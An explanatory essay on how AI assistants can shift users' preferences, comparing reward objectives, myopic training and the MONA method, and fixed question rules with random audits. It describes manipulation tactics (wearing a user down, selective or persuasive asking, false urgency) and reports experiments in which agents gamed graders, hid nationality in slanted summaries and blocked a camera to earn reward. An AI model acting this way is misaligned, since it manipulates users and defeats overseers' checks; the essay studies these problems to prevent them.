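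What "doing nothing" means for a personal assistant is also unclear. It could mean a silent assistant or no assistant at all, and Ruth's tastes might develop differently in each case. With a large platform, researchers can take the system away from randomly chosen users and compare them with the rest. *Constructive Alignment* cites a study that did this with Facebook before the 2018 US election. People who lost access became less politically polarised and reported greater well-being. Researchers can't make this comparison for Ruth alone, because they can't observe her with and without her assistant at the same time.

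### A careful user after one unrequested purchase

Suppose Ruth likes to be consulted. She values each question from her agent at +2 and each action it takes without asking at −4. A single purchase made without asking would permanently change her preferences, and from then on she would value each action without asking at +5 and each question at +1. Doing nothing scores 0, and neither doing nothing nor asking changes her preferences. These numbers are invented.

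*Real-time reward* scores each step by the preferences Ruth has at that step. Over H steps, an assistant that always asks earns 2H. One that never asks loses 4 on the first step and gains 5 on each of the others:

−4 + 5(H − 1) = 5H − 9.

Over three steps, making Ruth hands-off and always asking her both score 6. There is no influence incentive, because always asking is still one of the best policies. Over any longer period, every best policy makes Ruth hands-off. At ten steps, making her hands-off scores 41, while always asking scores 20.

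*Initial reward* scores every step by the preferences Ruth started with, so ten unrequested actions score −40. *Final reward* scores every step by the preferences she ends up with, including the steps before she changed. By the end, she is happy even about the purchase that first annoyed her, so the same ten actions score 50.

| Course over ten steps | Real-time reward | Initial reward | Final reward |
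|---|---|---|---|
| Always ask | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Never ask | 41 | −40 | 50 |

Final reward favours changing her preferences even if there is only one step, because the purchase is judged by the preferences she has after it. The purchase then scores 5, while a question scores 2.

Carroll and colleagues call a situation *normatively ambiguous* if no policy is best by every reward function the person could come to have. Ruth's case qualifies because always asking scores higher than never asking by her careful preferences (20 versus −40) but lower by her hands-off preferences (10 versus 50). Collecting more data about her wouldn't resolve the ambiguity, because the example already assumes that the assistant knows exactly how she would feel in either state.

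Developers make this choice whenever they pick a training method, whether or not they notice. According to Carroll and colleagues, training a recommender to maximise clicks over time comes close to real-time reward, since each click reflects what the user wants at that moment. A system that first learns a model of the user's preferences and then optimises it over a long interaction resembles initial reward. Training a language model on people's ratings of finished answers resembles final reward, because raters judge an answer after it may have persuaded them. These matches rest on simplifying assumptions, and the same method can fit different objectives depending on how a step is defined.

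The figure of 41 depends on adding careful Ruth's scores to hands-off Ruth's as if both used the same scale. If her hands-off scores were 2 and 0.4 instead of 5 and 1, she would make the same choices, so nothing she does in either state shows which scale is right. But never asking would then score −4 + 9 × 2 = 14, less than the 20 for always asking.

Asking Ruth for more exact ratings could make matters worse. If careful Ruth knew how the assistant would use her scores, she could rate the first unrequested purchase at −30, lowering the total for never asking to 15. Hands-off Ruth could then raise her score from 5 to 6, bringing the total back up to 24. Carroll and colleagues compare this to strategic voting and point out that neither side would have a reason to stop.

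The philosopher Richard Pettigrew (2019) proposed taking a weighted average of a person's different utility functions. If careful Ruth's preferences have weight w and hands-off Ruth's have weight 1 − w, always asking scores 20w + 10(1 − w) and never asking scores −40w + 50(1 − w). Always asking is better when w exceeds 0.4. This method makes the value judgement explicit, but someone still has to choose w and a common scale. Carroll and colleagues add that if people reassess the weights at every decision, even reasonable weights can lead to inconsistent plans. Ruth might approve a plan while careful and abandon it once she was hands-off.

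### Keeping to the user's original preferences

Initial reward looks safe in the table because Ruth happened to start out careful. If the assistant had learned her preferences after the change, it would score unrequested actions at +5 from then on. Suppose her bank statement sometimes makes her careful again. The assistant would ignore this and keep buying things unasked, which would soon make her hands-off once more. Carroll and colleagues call this *reward lock-in*. Measuring her preferences again every year might not end the lock-in, since she would probably be hands-off at each measurement.

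An agent may also obstruct a harmless change in its user's preferences. Carroll and colleagues imagine a cooking game in which a player at first enjoys only delivering finished dishes, but would come to like handling onions after doing it once. Her original preferences give her no enjoyment from time spent on onions, so a robot partner that maximises reward under those preferences has a reason to stop her from picking up her first onion, even when picking it up would raise the team's score. Ruth's assistant could similarly hide how often it had guessed her answers correctly, so that she would keep wanting to be asked.

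Initial reward can even give an agent a reason to move someone away from the preferences it is optimising. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He never pursues this ambition on his own. His AI assistant could motivate him to, but once he lives as a poet, he dislikes it.

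By his original preferences, it is best to get him writing and keep him writing. Every best policy therefore makes him hate being a poet, which makes this an influence incentive. The assistant gains nothing from his dislike, which is a side effect of achieving what he used to want. By his current preferences, he then loses 10 at every step, and Carroll and colleagues note that one could construct cases with an arbitrarily large loss. A travel assistant could do something similar to a user who dreamed of visiting forty countries but hated airports by the twelfth.

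Whether an old wish should still guide the assistant may depend on what kind of wish it was. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who asks her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food and later orders fast food. The talk *Past Desires and Well-being* separates desires that are conditional on the person continuing to have them from desires that are not. Ruth's wish for a window seat is probably conditional, since she wants one only for as long as she likes them. Alice's wish is unconditional, because she made her request for times when she would want something else. Initial reward treats every preference as unconditional, while real-time reward treats them all as conditional.

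The talk argues against the view, held by H. E. Baber among others, that fulfilling a person's unconditional desire still contributes to her well-being after she has lost the desire. Even if that argument succeeds, the assistant shouldn't necessarily order Alice's fast food. She gave it an instruction, and there may be reasons unrelated to her well-being to keep to an agreement.

### Whether later approval makes a change legitimate

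Carroll and colleagues describe two cases in which an agent's action scores −100 before the user's preferences change and +100 afterwards. In one, a recommender shows conspiracy theories to Bob, who hates them until he comes to believe them and then wants more. In the other, an AI trainer nudges Diana to exercise when she is tired. She resents the nudge at first but welcomes it once she has energy.

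Many people would condemn the recommender and accept the trainer. If they are right, no formula that uses only the states, probabilities and rewards can give the correct answer in both cases. A fuller description could include whatever distinguishes the two cases, but Carroll and colleagues doubt that designers could specify everything relevant for a system that people use in many areas of life.

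Bob and Diana both approve afterwards. The case for relying on their approval assumes that each person is the best judge of how her own life is going, and that she can judge only by the preferences she has at the time. It seems to follow that a change in her preferences is legitimate if she is glad of it later. Carroll and colleagues attribute a standard of this kind to L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein (2019), who hold that a nudge is legitimate if it leaves people better off "as judged by themselves" afterwards.

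Both premises may be true and the conclusion still false, because the change may have altered the standards she judges it by. Her approval is then an effect of the change, so it can't be independent evidence in the change's favour. An agent good enough at producing approval could justify anything this way. Bob's conversion and the purchase that made Ruth hands-off both pass the test.

A defender of the approval test could reply that all preferences have outside causes. Parents, friends and teachers shape what people care about, and if that disqualified a person's judgement, nobody's would count. This is a good reply to the claim that outside influence is always illegitimate. But the test still can't separate good influences from bad ones, because people can come to approve of the changes that either kind produces.

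Pettigrew (2022) suggested a stricter test for nudges, under which the people nudged must agree both before and after that the nudge is beneficial. This test rules out the recommender converting Bob and the assistant making Ruth hands-off. But it also rules out the trainer nudging Diana, and any teacher overcoming a pupil's dislike of a subject. The test works better as a sufficient condition than as a necessary one. A nudge that a person approves of both before and after is hard to object to, provided that nobody manipulated her earlier opinion.

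Kanwal and Tran use later approval as one constraint among several. Their *reflective endorsement* constraint rules out a course of events if the person's dissatisfaction with it, judged by her final preferences, exceeds a set tolerance. It would rule out making the reluctant poet write, since he ends up unhappy with the result. It would allow the unrequested purchases because Ruth ends up with no regrets, so the constraint does not rule out changes that remove the person's regret.

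Kanwal and Tran also propose a constraint that limits conflict between layers of preference, from momentary wants to goals, identity and values. This could help Ruth. If she wants the questions to stop but still cares about controlling her spending, that conflict suggests the assistant has worn her down. But if the pressure lasts long enough, her values might change too, and the conflict would disappear. Kanwal and Tran's proposal is an untested sketch, and an assistant would have to infer all these layers from what Ruth says and does.

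Parfit (1973) argued that past commitments bind a person less when the psychological connections between her earlier and later selves are weak, which suggests a different reason to favour the later preferences. The argument is plausible for a promise made fifty years ago, but it gives the assistant almost no reason to disregard Ruth's original wishes, because a week after the purchase she has the same memories, friends and plans as before. Applied to influence, it would also have the perverse result that an agent could make someone's earlier objections matter less by changing her more thoroughly.

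If approval can't settle the matter, how the change came about may settle it. Nora Ammann argues in *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* that people's values can change legitimately or illegitimately, and that AI systems should not cause illegitimate changes or prevent legitimate ones. The second requirement counts against lock-in, because an assistant that kept Ruth careful for ever would fail her if she had good reason to change.

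### Learning to delegate or being worn down

Ruth's scores of −4 and then +5 could come about in two quite different ways. Suppose the assistant buys a train ticket without asking her. She might spend an hour failing to cancel it, conclude that objecting is pointless, and let the assistant do as it likes from then on. Or she might see that it is the ticket she would have picked, and realise that she has been wasting her evenings answering questions the assistant could have answered itself.

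*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes genuine changes of value from changes that come from learning. If Ruth has always wanted good bookings for little effort, the well-chosen ticket taught her something about the assistant without changing that underlying preference. Her new attitude to being asked is better informed than the old one. After a genuine change of value, the new preferences are no better informed than the old ones, so the person can't justify them on that basis.

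But Ruth also learns from the ticket she can't cancel that resisting takes her an hour, so learning a fact is not enough to make a change legitimate. It matters that one fact is about how well the assistant serves her and the other is about how hard it is to stop, especially if the assistant or its developer made stopping hard.

This suggests watching how Ruth reacts when the facts change. If her trust rests on good bookings, a run of bad ones should make her want to be asked again, but if she has merely given up, she may put up with them. In the invented example, one purchase made her hands-off "for good". That permanence is a warning sign, because well-founded trust should end if the reasons for it no longer hold.

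The developer could also offer her a single button that brings the questions back. If she sees it and chooses not to use it, that is better evidence than her silence. Neither check is conclusive, since people often leave defaults alone and can trust a bad assistant for too long.

People can also have views about how they want to change, which *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) calls preference-change preferences. The paper distinguishes permissible change from manipulation. Ruth might be happy to be persuaded to delegate by the agent's good record, but not by constant interruptions. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their model can express such views only indirectly, because its reward functions score actions and their results, not the change from one θ to another.

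A user can also learn to delegate for good reasons. Suppose that for four bookings, the assistant asks Ruth and shows her what it would have chosen. Its choices match hers, so she tells it to book trains by itself, and it makes the next six bookings without asking. By her original scores, this comes to 4 × 2 − 6 × 4 = −16, compared with 20 for always asking. Initial reward therefore rejects this behaviour, and so does a before-and-after test that uses the same scores.

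That seems wrong, and part of the problem is how the example describes the action. Careful Ruth objected to purchases she hadn't authorised. If the state s records her permission, her original preferences might score a permitted booking at +5, and the whole course would then score 4 × 2 + 6 × 5 = 38. It scores 4 × 1 + 6 × 5 = 34 by her hands-off preferences, compared with 10 for always asking. Under this description, she prefers the course to constant questions both before and after her preferences change.

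The better description helps only if the user's permission is meaningful. For that, she needs a fair sample of the assistant's choices, a neutral question and an easy way to withdraw her permission. If the assistant showed her its guesses for four easy bookings and left out the difficult ones, she would reasonably trust it, but the evidence would be misleading.

Suppose the assistant did wear Ruth down, and she now tells it to stop asking about trains. It should usually do as she says. If it overruled her because it considered her new preference illegitimate, it would be claiming the authority to decide which of her wishes are really hers. But obeying her doesn't commit the developer to real-time reward, under which the assistant earns 45 points for the nine contented steps after the first purchase. The developer can have the assistant act on her present preferences without using them to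 judge whether it was right to change her.

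## Objectives that look only one step ahead

If the assistant earned nothing from Ruth's later approvals, it would have nothing to gain by wearing her down. A *myopic objective* credits each action only with its immediate reward. The argument for using one is short:

- Steering a user pays later, when she approves more requests or objects less.
- An agent with a myopic objective gives later reward no weight.
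- The agent therefore has no reason to steer her.

An ordinary learning agent chooses its action to maximise the expected value of

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀ is the reward for the present action, r₁ the reward at the next step, and so on. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much later rewards count. A myopic agent has γ = 0, so only r₀ is left.

Both premises have exceptions. Some influence increases reward immediately, so an agent can benefit from it without giving the future any weight. A training procedure can also favour later reward even when the objective ignores it. For example, population-based training selected short-sighted learners that had set up their own later rewards. Even if both premises hold, an agent with no reason to steer its user may still do so as a side effect.

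### What a shorter horizon prevents

An agent's *optimisation horizon* is the number of steps over which its training adds up reward. Researchers have disagreed about whether short or long horizons are safer. Carroll and colleagues explain the disagreement by noting that the horizon affects which kinds of influence an agent can learn, whether that influence increases its reward, and whether the reward reflects the influence's long-term downsides.

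An agent can't learn a kind of influence that takes more steps than its horizon. If it takes twenty trivial questions to get Ruth into the habit of saying yes, training with a five-step horizon won't teach the assistant to do it. But the same limit also keeps the assistant from learning good influence, such as teaching her over twenty messages how to compare insurance policies.

Even when an agent can influence its user, doing so may lose it more reward than it gains. Converting Bob to conspiracy theories lowers the recommender's reward at first, makes no net difference over two steps, and raises the total over three. Similarly, making Ruth hands-off yielded more reward than always asking her only over more than three steps.

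Carroll and colleagues prove a result for simple cases in which a person has two possible reward functions, the agent can switch her from one to the other but not back, and every action has a predictable result. Suppose that after the switch, some policy earns more reward per step in the long run than any policy could earn without it. Then, over a long enough horizon, every policy that is best by real-time reward makes the switch, because the gain keeps growing and eventually exceeds the limited loss from switching. For example, an influence that loses 600 points at first and gains 2 at each later step makes up the loss after 300 steps, which is less than a year at one step per day.

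The theorem applies to the undiscounted sum of rewards. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the later gains in this example add at most 2 × 0.99/(1 − 0.99) = 198 points to the discounted total, so the influence no longer increases that total. A designer can therefore remove the incentive for influence whose gains arrive slowly without making the agent fully myopic, but has to know roughly how slowly those gains arrive.

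### Influence that pays immediately

An objective that looks only one step ahead can also leave out the later harm from influencing a user. In Carroll and colleagues' clickbait example, a misleading headline earns more than proper news from a reader who still trusts the site, but it leaves her disillusioned and less responsive to whatever the site shows her next. A recommender that looks one step ahead chooses clickbait for any reader who still trusts the site, while a longer horizon gives it a reason to protect that trust. According to Carroll and colleagues, YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait.

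Ruth's assistant could do something similar with false urgency. Suppose that telling her "only one room left" earns 3 points and a plain question earns 2. After she catches the exaggeration, each later question earns only 1.8. Over H steps, plain questions earn 2H, while one urgent question followed by plain ones earns 3 + 1.8(H − 1). Starting with the urgent question earns more over five steps or fewer, the same over six, and less over seven or more.

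The assistant therefore needs a horizon of more than six steps to avoid exaggerating but at most three to avoid making Ruth hands-off, so no horizon prevents both. Carroll and colleagues also construct a case in which the same influence is best over short and long horizons but not over medium ones. So testing an agent at one horizon doesn't show that a longer or shorter one is safe.

Favourable wording can increase the agent's reward in the same step that the agent uses it. In the household supplies example, an assistant that gets a point for each approval expects 0.75 points from the favourable wording and 0.45 from the neutral one, whatever happens afterwards. It can also increase its immediate reward by asking only about purchases that Ruth is likely to approve. A myopic objective is therefore more useful against preference shifts, which usually benefit the agent later, than against framing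 or selective asking.

### Why a one-step agent would not ask

The benefit of a useful question also comes later, when the assistant acts on Ruth's answer, while the interruption is immediate. A myopic objective therefore removes the assistant's reason to ask as well as its reason to steer.

Suppose Ruth wants one of two hotels, and the assistant is 60% sure which. Booking the right one earns a reward of 10, booking the wrong one earns −10, and asking her earns −1. Ruth always answers correctly. Booking at once has an expected reward of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2, while asking first and then booking earns −1 + 10 = 9. But an agent that looks only one step ahead counts only the −1 for asking, because the 10 comes a step later, so it books without asking. It would do the same even if it considered the two hotels equally likely, because booking at once would then have an expected reward of 0, which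 is still higher than −1.

The designer could add a bonus to the assistant's score for asking. Here the bonus has to exceed 3 for asking to score more than booking at once, which scores 2. If the assistant were 90% sure, booking at once would score 8 and the bonus would have to exceed 9, although asking would still be the better choice.

A fixed bonus of 10 would work for these hotels, because the answer always makes the next step worth 10. But if the decision is about a sandwich worth 1 or −1, each question scores 9 with the bonus, more than the sandwich ever can, so the assistant never stops asking. The bonus has to match what the answer is worth in each case.

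Giving the bonus only for approved requests creates another problem, because the assistant can increase its average bonus by asking persuasively. Suppose the assistant names the hotel it favours and receives 4.5 if Ruth says yes. That hotel is the one she prefers 60% of the time, and she says yes to a plain question only in those cases, so the bonus averages 2.7. A persuasive question also gets a yes in half of the cases where she would prefer the other hotel, which raises the approval rate to 80% and the average bonus to 3.6.

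| What the assistant does | One-step score | Value to Ruth |
|---|---|---|
| Books without asking | 2 | 2 |
| Asks plainly | 1.7 | 9 |
| Asks persuasively | 2.6 | 5 |

The persuasive question gets the highest score, and the plain one, which is best for Ruth, gets the lowest. A larger bonus would make the plain question score higher than not asking, but the persuasive question would still score highest. Rewarding every request, whatever the answer, would remove the incentive to persuade, though the designer would still have to set the right amount.

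### Combining one-step training with a far-sighted overseer

In *MONA* ("myopic optimization with non-myopic approval"), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) propose a way to set such bonuses case by case. At each step, an overseer estimates how much the agent's action improves its prospects for the rest of the task. The agent then maximises its immediate reward plus this approval, with no credit for later rewards.

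In the hotel example, an overseer who understands the situation would value the answer at 10. Asking then scores −1 + 10 = 9, compared with 2 for booking at once, so a one-step agent asks. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval equals the future reward an optimal policy would earn, one-step optimisation finds an optimal policy. If it equals the future reward an expert would earn, the agent does at least as well as the expert.

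Farquhar and colleagues designed MONA to prevent *reward hacking*, in which an agent earns a high reward in a way its designers wouldn't want. MONA addresses hacks that take several steps, where an early action sets up a later reward. They show that an ordinary agent has an incentive to control all its future states and rewards, while a MONA agent has an incentive to control only the current state, reward and approval. A MONA agent can therefore still gain by misleading the overseer about its present action, but not by making her easier to mislead later.

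MONA was tested in three settings. In one, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. A second model rated the tests for correctness but was not told to check whether they covered the whole problem. With ordinary reinforcement learning, Gemini learned to write correct but trivial tests that a bad program could pass. With MONA, Gemini's measured reward was lower, but its programs did better on separate, thorough tests.

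But trivial tests are also correct, so it isn't obvious why the MONA agent avoided them. Filan (2025) raised this in an interview with David Lindner, one of the researchers. Lindner thought the rating model probably gave higher ratings to fuller tests, although correctness was the only criterion in its instructions. His team had not tried rewarding correctness alone.

One-step training removed the extra reward for easy tests, and the overseer's mild dislike of them may then have given the agent a reason to avoid them. If the assistant's overseer doesn't object to trivial questions, MONA gives the assistant no reason to avoid them.

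The second experiment is closer to the problem of wording a request. A model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decided whether to approve the loan using only the rewritten text. In the invented data, nationality always predicted the right decision, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time.

With ordinary training, the model learned to signal an applicant's nationality through the tone of its summary. It described a Welsh teacher's finances favourably but expressed more doubt about those of an otherwise identical English teacher. With MONA, the model scored about as well as it could without using nationality, and changing the applicant's nationality made no difference to its performance.

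Farquhar and colleagues then had a second model, which they didn't train further, make the loan decision from the summary, and used the resulting score as approval instead of judging the summary itself. The slanted summaries came back. The agent was still looking only one step ahead, but the approval now reflected how the slant affected the second model's decision. An assistant would face the same incentive if its approval depended on what Ruth decided after reading its request.

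### The grid experiment and a partial replication

The third experiment used a small grid where the agent earned a point for each box it pushed into a hole. A camera ended the task after one box, but the agent could block its view with one box and score twice. Agents with longer horizons learned to block the camera, but the one-step agent didn't. When Farquhar and colleagues added errors to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to perform well, though at some horizons it could still do so without blocking the camera.

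Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, reran the simplest version of this experiment and checked the published results for the neural network version without repeating its full training. With ordinary training, the agent hacked the reward 91.5% of the time and behaved as intended 7.7% of the time. With MONA, these figures were 0% and 99.9%.

Those results relied on an exact formula for the approval. Heath replaced it with a learned overseer, which estimated from examples whether an action belonged to the intended behaviour or to the hack. The best run had no hacking, but the agent behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time. Heath trained the agent for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and ran most versions only once. As Heath points out, an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack. The result doesn't show whether learned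 approval would remain safe once the agent became competent.

### The cost in performance

A MONA agent almost always earns less measured reward than an ordinary one. This helped in the programming experiment, where the measured reward was misleading, but it hurts when the measure is accurate. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of Move 37, which AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Top players thought it was a blunder before they recognised it as brilliant. An overseer who couldn't see the point of the move wouldn't have approved it, so a MONA agent would have struggled to learn it.

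Filan thinks this example may overstate the loss, because Lee and the commentators took the move seriously once they had seen it. He suggests training a Go program on a strong amateur's approval to see how far it could surpass the amateur. Lindner similarly hopes that an agent trained on people's approval could become better than they are, because people can often recognise a good research proposal that they wouldn't have thought of.

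A travel assistant would miss unusual plans whose advantages the overseer can't see, such as an odd route that avoids a likely delay. This loss may be acceptable. Developers can also let the agent optimise over a few steps in the ordinary way and rely on the overseer's approval for anything beyond them. This usually improves performance and gives the agent more opportunity for hacking, but not always. Farquhar and colleagues construct a case in which an agent looking one step ahead earns 91 and one looking two steps ahead earns −91.

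In 2025, the researchers who proposed MONA advised against using it for the systems of the time, because developers could probably still detect and correct those systems' reward hacks. They recommended it mainly for future systems and for cases where even a low rate of hidden failures would be unacceptable.

### When the overseer is the user

The overseers in these experiments were language models and formulas, which don't get tired of questions. Ruth is the obvious overseer for a personal assistant because she knows best which decisions matter to her, but the assistant can influence her answers and preferences.

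If the user rates each question as it arrives, she feels the interruption before she sees the benefit. In the hotel example, the assistant asks only if she includes more than 3 points of future value in her rating. On a busy evening she might include only 1, and the assistant would learn to book without asking, although the answer was worth 10. Her rating also depends on the wording. Adding "I want to get this right for you" may make a question seem more useful without making her answer more informative.

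If the user waited until after the trip to rate the questions, she would know whether they had helped, but her rating would depend on the outcome, as it did when the slanted loan summaries returned. She would also judge by whatever preferences she had after the trip, so the one-step reward would include any change the questions had caused. To prevent this, she would have to rate each question before the assistant acts on her answer, relying on her forecast of whether the question will help.

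One-step training also does nothing to reverse a change that has already happened. If Bob comes to like conspiracy theories for some other reason, a one-step objective favours showing him more, which locks in his new views. If Ruth gives questions low ratings because she is tired, the assistant follows her ratings and asks fewer. It gains nothing by tiring her, but it has no reason to wait until she has rested and ask again.

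The developer could instead have a reviewer approve each question before Ruth sees it. The reviewer wouldn't know her answer, so the assistant couldn't raise its score by persuading her to say yes. But the reviewer would know less about what Ruth wants than she does, and could still misjudge the future.

Filan put to Lindner an objection by Richard Ngo about that last risk. Suppose an AI system is writing a book, and an overseer reads the first paragraph. She correctly predicts that the book will sell but doesn't realise that it will be propaganda, so she approves. The system has then earned its reward in one step for starting a harmful plan. Filan adds that an overseer who foresaw neither the sales nor the propaganda would have no reason to reward the paragraph, and one who foresaw both would reject it, so the danger arises when she foresees only the sales.

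A reviewer of Ruth's assistant could make this mistake by correctly predicting that a friendly trivial question each morning will raise approval rates, but not realising that they will rise because Ruth stops reading the requests. Lindner accepts that a harmful plan could be best under MONA, but thinks training is unlikely to find one because the early steps of such plans usually look strange to people. This argument is convincing for an agent that pushes a box in front of a camera, but less so for trivial questions, which look like ordinary politeness.

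### Why next-token training does not make a model myopic

Language models first learn to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a large collection of text. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* argues that an assistant built on such a model need not be short-sighted, even though this objective appears to look only one step ahead. Predicting the next token can require predicting what comes later. For example, a model can better predict the next move in the record of a chess game if it accounts for how the opponent would reply.

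In a transformer, the usual design for language models, the computation at each token can use results from earlier tokens. Training adjusts the earlier computation to reduce errors at later tokens as well as at the current one, so the model may sacrifice a little accuracy at the current token to predict later ones better.

Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, measured this by training some models normally and others without the signal from later errors. On an artificial task designed to reward advance work, the normal models had errors below 0.1, while the others had errors between 0.97 and 1.26. Always answering zero gave an error of 1.26. On ordinary text, removing the signal made little difference to small language models, apparently because most of what they computed for the current token was also useful later. The difference grew with model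 size and was no longer negligible at 2.8 billion parameters.

Preparing for later tokens is different from steering a person. When a model trains on existing text, its predictions can't change that text, so training doesn't reward it for making the rest easier to predict. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* calls this *consequence-blindness*. It holds only partly when the training text includes output from earlier models, and it no longer holds when developers train a model on conversations, where each reply affects what the user says next.

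Consequence-blind training can still produce a model that knows how to steer people. The training text includes salespeople and negotiators who build trust over many messages before making a request, and a model that predicts them well can imitate them. If developers then train it as an assistant on a one-step objective, a friendly message that prepares the user for a later request earns no extra reward for that preparation. But it also loses no reward unless the overseer objects, so the habit can survive training. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this limit for MONA, which removes a training incentive for long plans but doesn't guarantee that the model won't follow one.

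## Question rules that the agent does not control

A developer who is unsure what an agent learned in training can still stop it from deciding when and how to question its user. Under a *fixed query policy*, the developer or the user sets the rule for asking beforehand, software outside the agent carries it out, and the agent can't change the rule while working. For Ruth's assistant, the rule might be that Ruth sees a standard form with no box ticked at seven in the evening before any purchase over €50.

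That rule fixes what triggers a question, who is asked, how the question is worded, what the default is and when the question is asked. A developer can fix some of these and leave the rest to the agent, and each affects different problems.

| What the developer fixes | Selective asking | Framing | Preference shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Removed, unless the agent can affect what sets off the trigger | Left | Left, apart from habits formed by extra questions |
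| Person | The agent can't pick the more lenient person, but can still pick the cases | Left | Left |
| Wording | Left | Removed for phrasing, left for the facts in the request | Left |
| Default | Left | Removed for preselected answers | Left |
| Timing | Left | Removed for the order of requests, if the schedule sets it | Left |

Fixed timing also stops the agent from waiting until Ruth is tired to ask her, though she may be tired at seven anyway. Fixed wording can still be slanted, but the agent can't vary the slant from case to case.

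The last column hardly changes because most preference shifts don't come from questions. If the assistant books roomier seats for €45 each, the €50 rule never applies, and after a year Ruth may still come to want them. A rule about asking can prevent only the changes that asking causes, such as a habit of saying yes.

Fixing one part of a question rule can also achieve little unless another is fixed too. In the gridworld where both parents would answer "doctor", Armstrong and colleagues' agent took the money without asking anyone. If the designer had ruled that only the mother's answer counts, the agent could not have chosen between the parents, but it would still have gained by not asking her. The designer would have had to fix the trigger as well.

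### Triggers that depend on what the agent does

A fixed trigger is a rule for deciding, from the facts of a case, whether to involve a person. The agent can't change the rule, but it often affects the facts. Ruth's assistant chooses which hotels to consider, and if it considers only those under €50, she never sees a request. It may do this simply because she likes cheap hotels, but its choice would still keep answers about more expensive ones out of her log without breaking the rule.

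The assistant also controls the trigger in practice if the rule covers purchases that are "hard to reverse" and the assistant decides which ones those are. A separate classifier avoids this, but it makes mistakes too. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, built one that reads the name and description of each software tool an agent can use and decides whether the tool spends money, deletes things, sends messages and so on. When Yan simulated a rule blocking one kind of action, the classifier missed 14% of the tools that should have been blocked and wrongly blocked 4% of the others. Referring uncertain cases to the user cut the missed share to 11% but raised the wrongly blocked share to 7%.

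Some violations are visible only across several actions. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) give the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file and later asks to send the file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the tool is permitted, so a trigger that checks only the sending step doesn't fire. They propose a monitor that records what the agent did and which files were derived from which, without relying on the agent's own account.

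### Random audits

Even a trigger that the agent can't affect leaves some cases out of the log. In the earlier example, Ruth approved 760 of the 800 purchases the assistant asked about and would have approved 60 of the 200 it dropped, so the log showed 95% approval instead of 82%.

Suppose a random number generator outside the assistant now picks one in ten of the 200 dropped purchases and sends them to Ruth. She answers 20 extra questions and approves about 6. Each audited purchase represents ten dropped ones, so each of these approvals counts ten times:

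(760 + 6 × 10) / 1,000 = 82%.

In general, if a case has probability π of reaching the user, the estimate gives the user's answer a weight of 1/π. The case then counts π × 1/π = 1 time on average, however small π is. The 800 purchases that Ruth was certain to see keep a weight of 1. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) uses the same cancellation to estimate, from checks on only some of a model's answers, how changes to the model would affect its rate of reward hacking. Statisticians have long used such weights, and *Importance Weighted Active Learning* (Beygelzimer, 2008) applied them to programs that choose which examples people label.

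Any one audit may miss the true figure of 82%. If Ruth approves 4 of the 20 instead of 6, the estimate is 80%, and if she approves 8, it is 84%. The estimate falls between 80% and 84% about four times in five. At an audit rate of one in a hundred, she would answer only two questions, and the estimate could only be 76%, 86% or 96%. Estimates at that rate would still average 82% over many repetitions, although none of the three possible values equals it.

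Ao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence*, analyse this trade-off for companies choosing between versions of a service, such as support chatbots. A language model scores every case, and people audit some of them. They derive an upper bound on the cost of a reliable choice that grows with 1/π², where π is the lowest audit probability, so auditing very rarely to save money can raise the total cost.

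The assistant's predictions can make the estimate more precise. Suppose it assigns each of the 200 dropped purchases a probability that Ruth would approve it, and these add up to 50 expected approvals. The developer starts from 50 and corrects it using the audits. If Ruth approves 6 of the 20 audited purchases and the assistant predicted 5, the difference of 1 is multiplied by ten, because one in ten purchases was audited, and the estimate becomes 60. Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, show that this kind of estimate is right on average even if the predictions are bad. Good predictions only make it vary less.

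A simulation tested the method on a comparison of four agents whose work another language model judged. Correcting the judge's scores with a single overall error rate left errors of up to 24.5 percentage points and never ranked the agents correctly in 250 attempts. Random human audits kept the average error for every agent below 0.3 points.

Audits are most useful where answers are hardest to predict, so Ameur and colleagues set the audit probability in proportion to √(p(1 − p)), where p is the predicted chance of a yes. For Ruth, the square root is 0.22 for the group with 95% approval and 0.46 for the dropped purchases, which have 30% approval. If she could answer only some of the requests in each group, the dropped purchases should therefore be audited at about twice the rate. The benefit varies. In Ameur and colleagues' simulation, auditing everything at the same rate gave only 7.7% more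 variance than the best allocation, while Ao and colleagues roughly halved their costs in synthetic tests.

### Why chance has to pick the cases

Auditing only the 20 dropped purchases the assistant is least sure about can bias the estimate. Ruth might approve 10 of those, and multiplying by ten would give an estimate of 86%. Ao and colleagues prove that when a system sends people the cases it is uncertain about, then treats their answers as representative, the estimate can stay wrong however many answers it collects. The probability of auditing a case may still depend on the assistant's uncertainty, as long as somebody records that probability, every case has some chance of selection, and the draw doesn't depend on the answer.

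A developer could also try to repair an old log without asking new questions, by modelling why the assistant dropped each purchase. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) explains that standard adjustments can remove the bias if the records contain everything that influenced both the selection and the outcome, but not if, for example, the assistant dropped a concert because of a remark in an email that nobody saved. With a random audit, the developer knows the selection probability without reconstructing the assistant's reasons.

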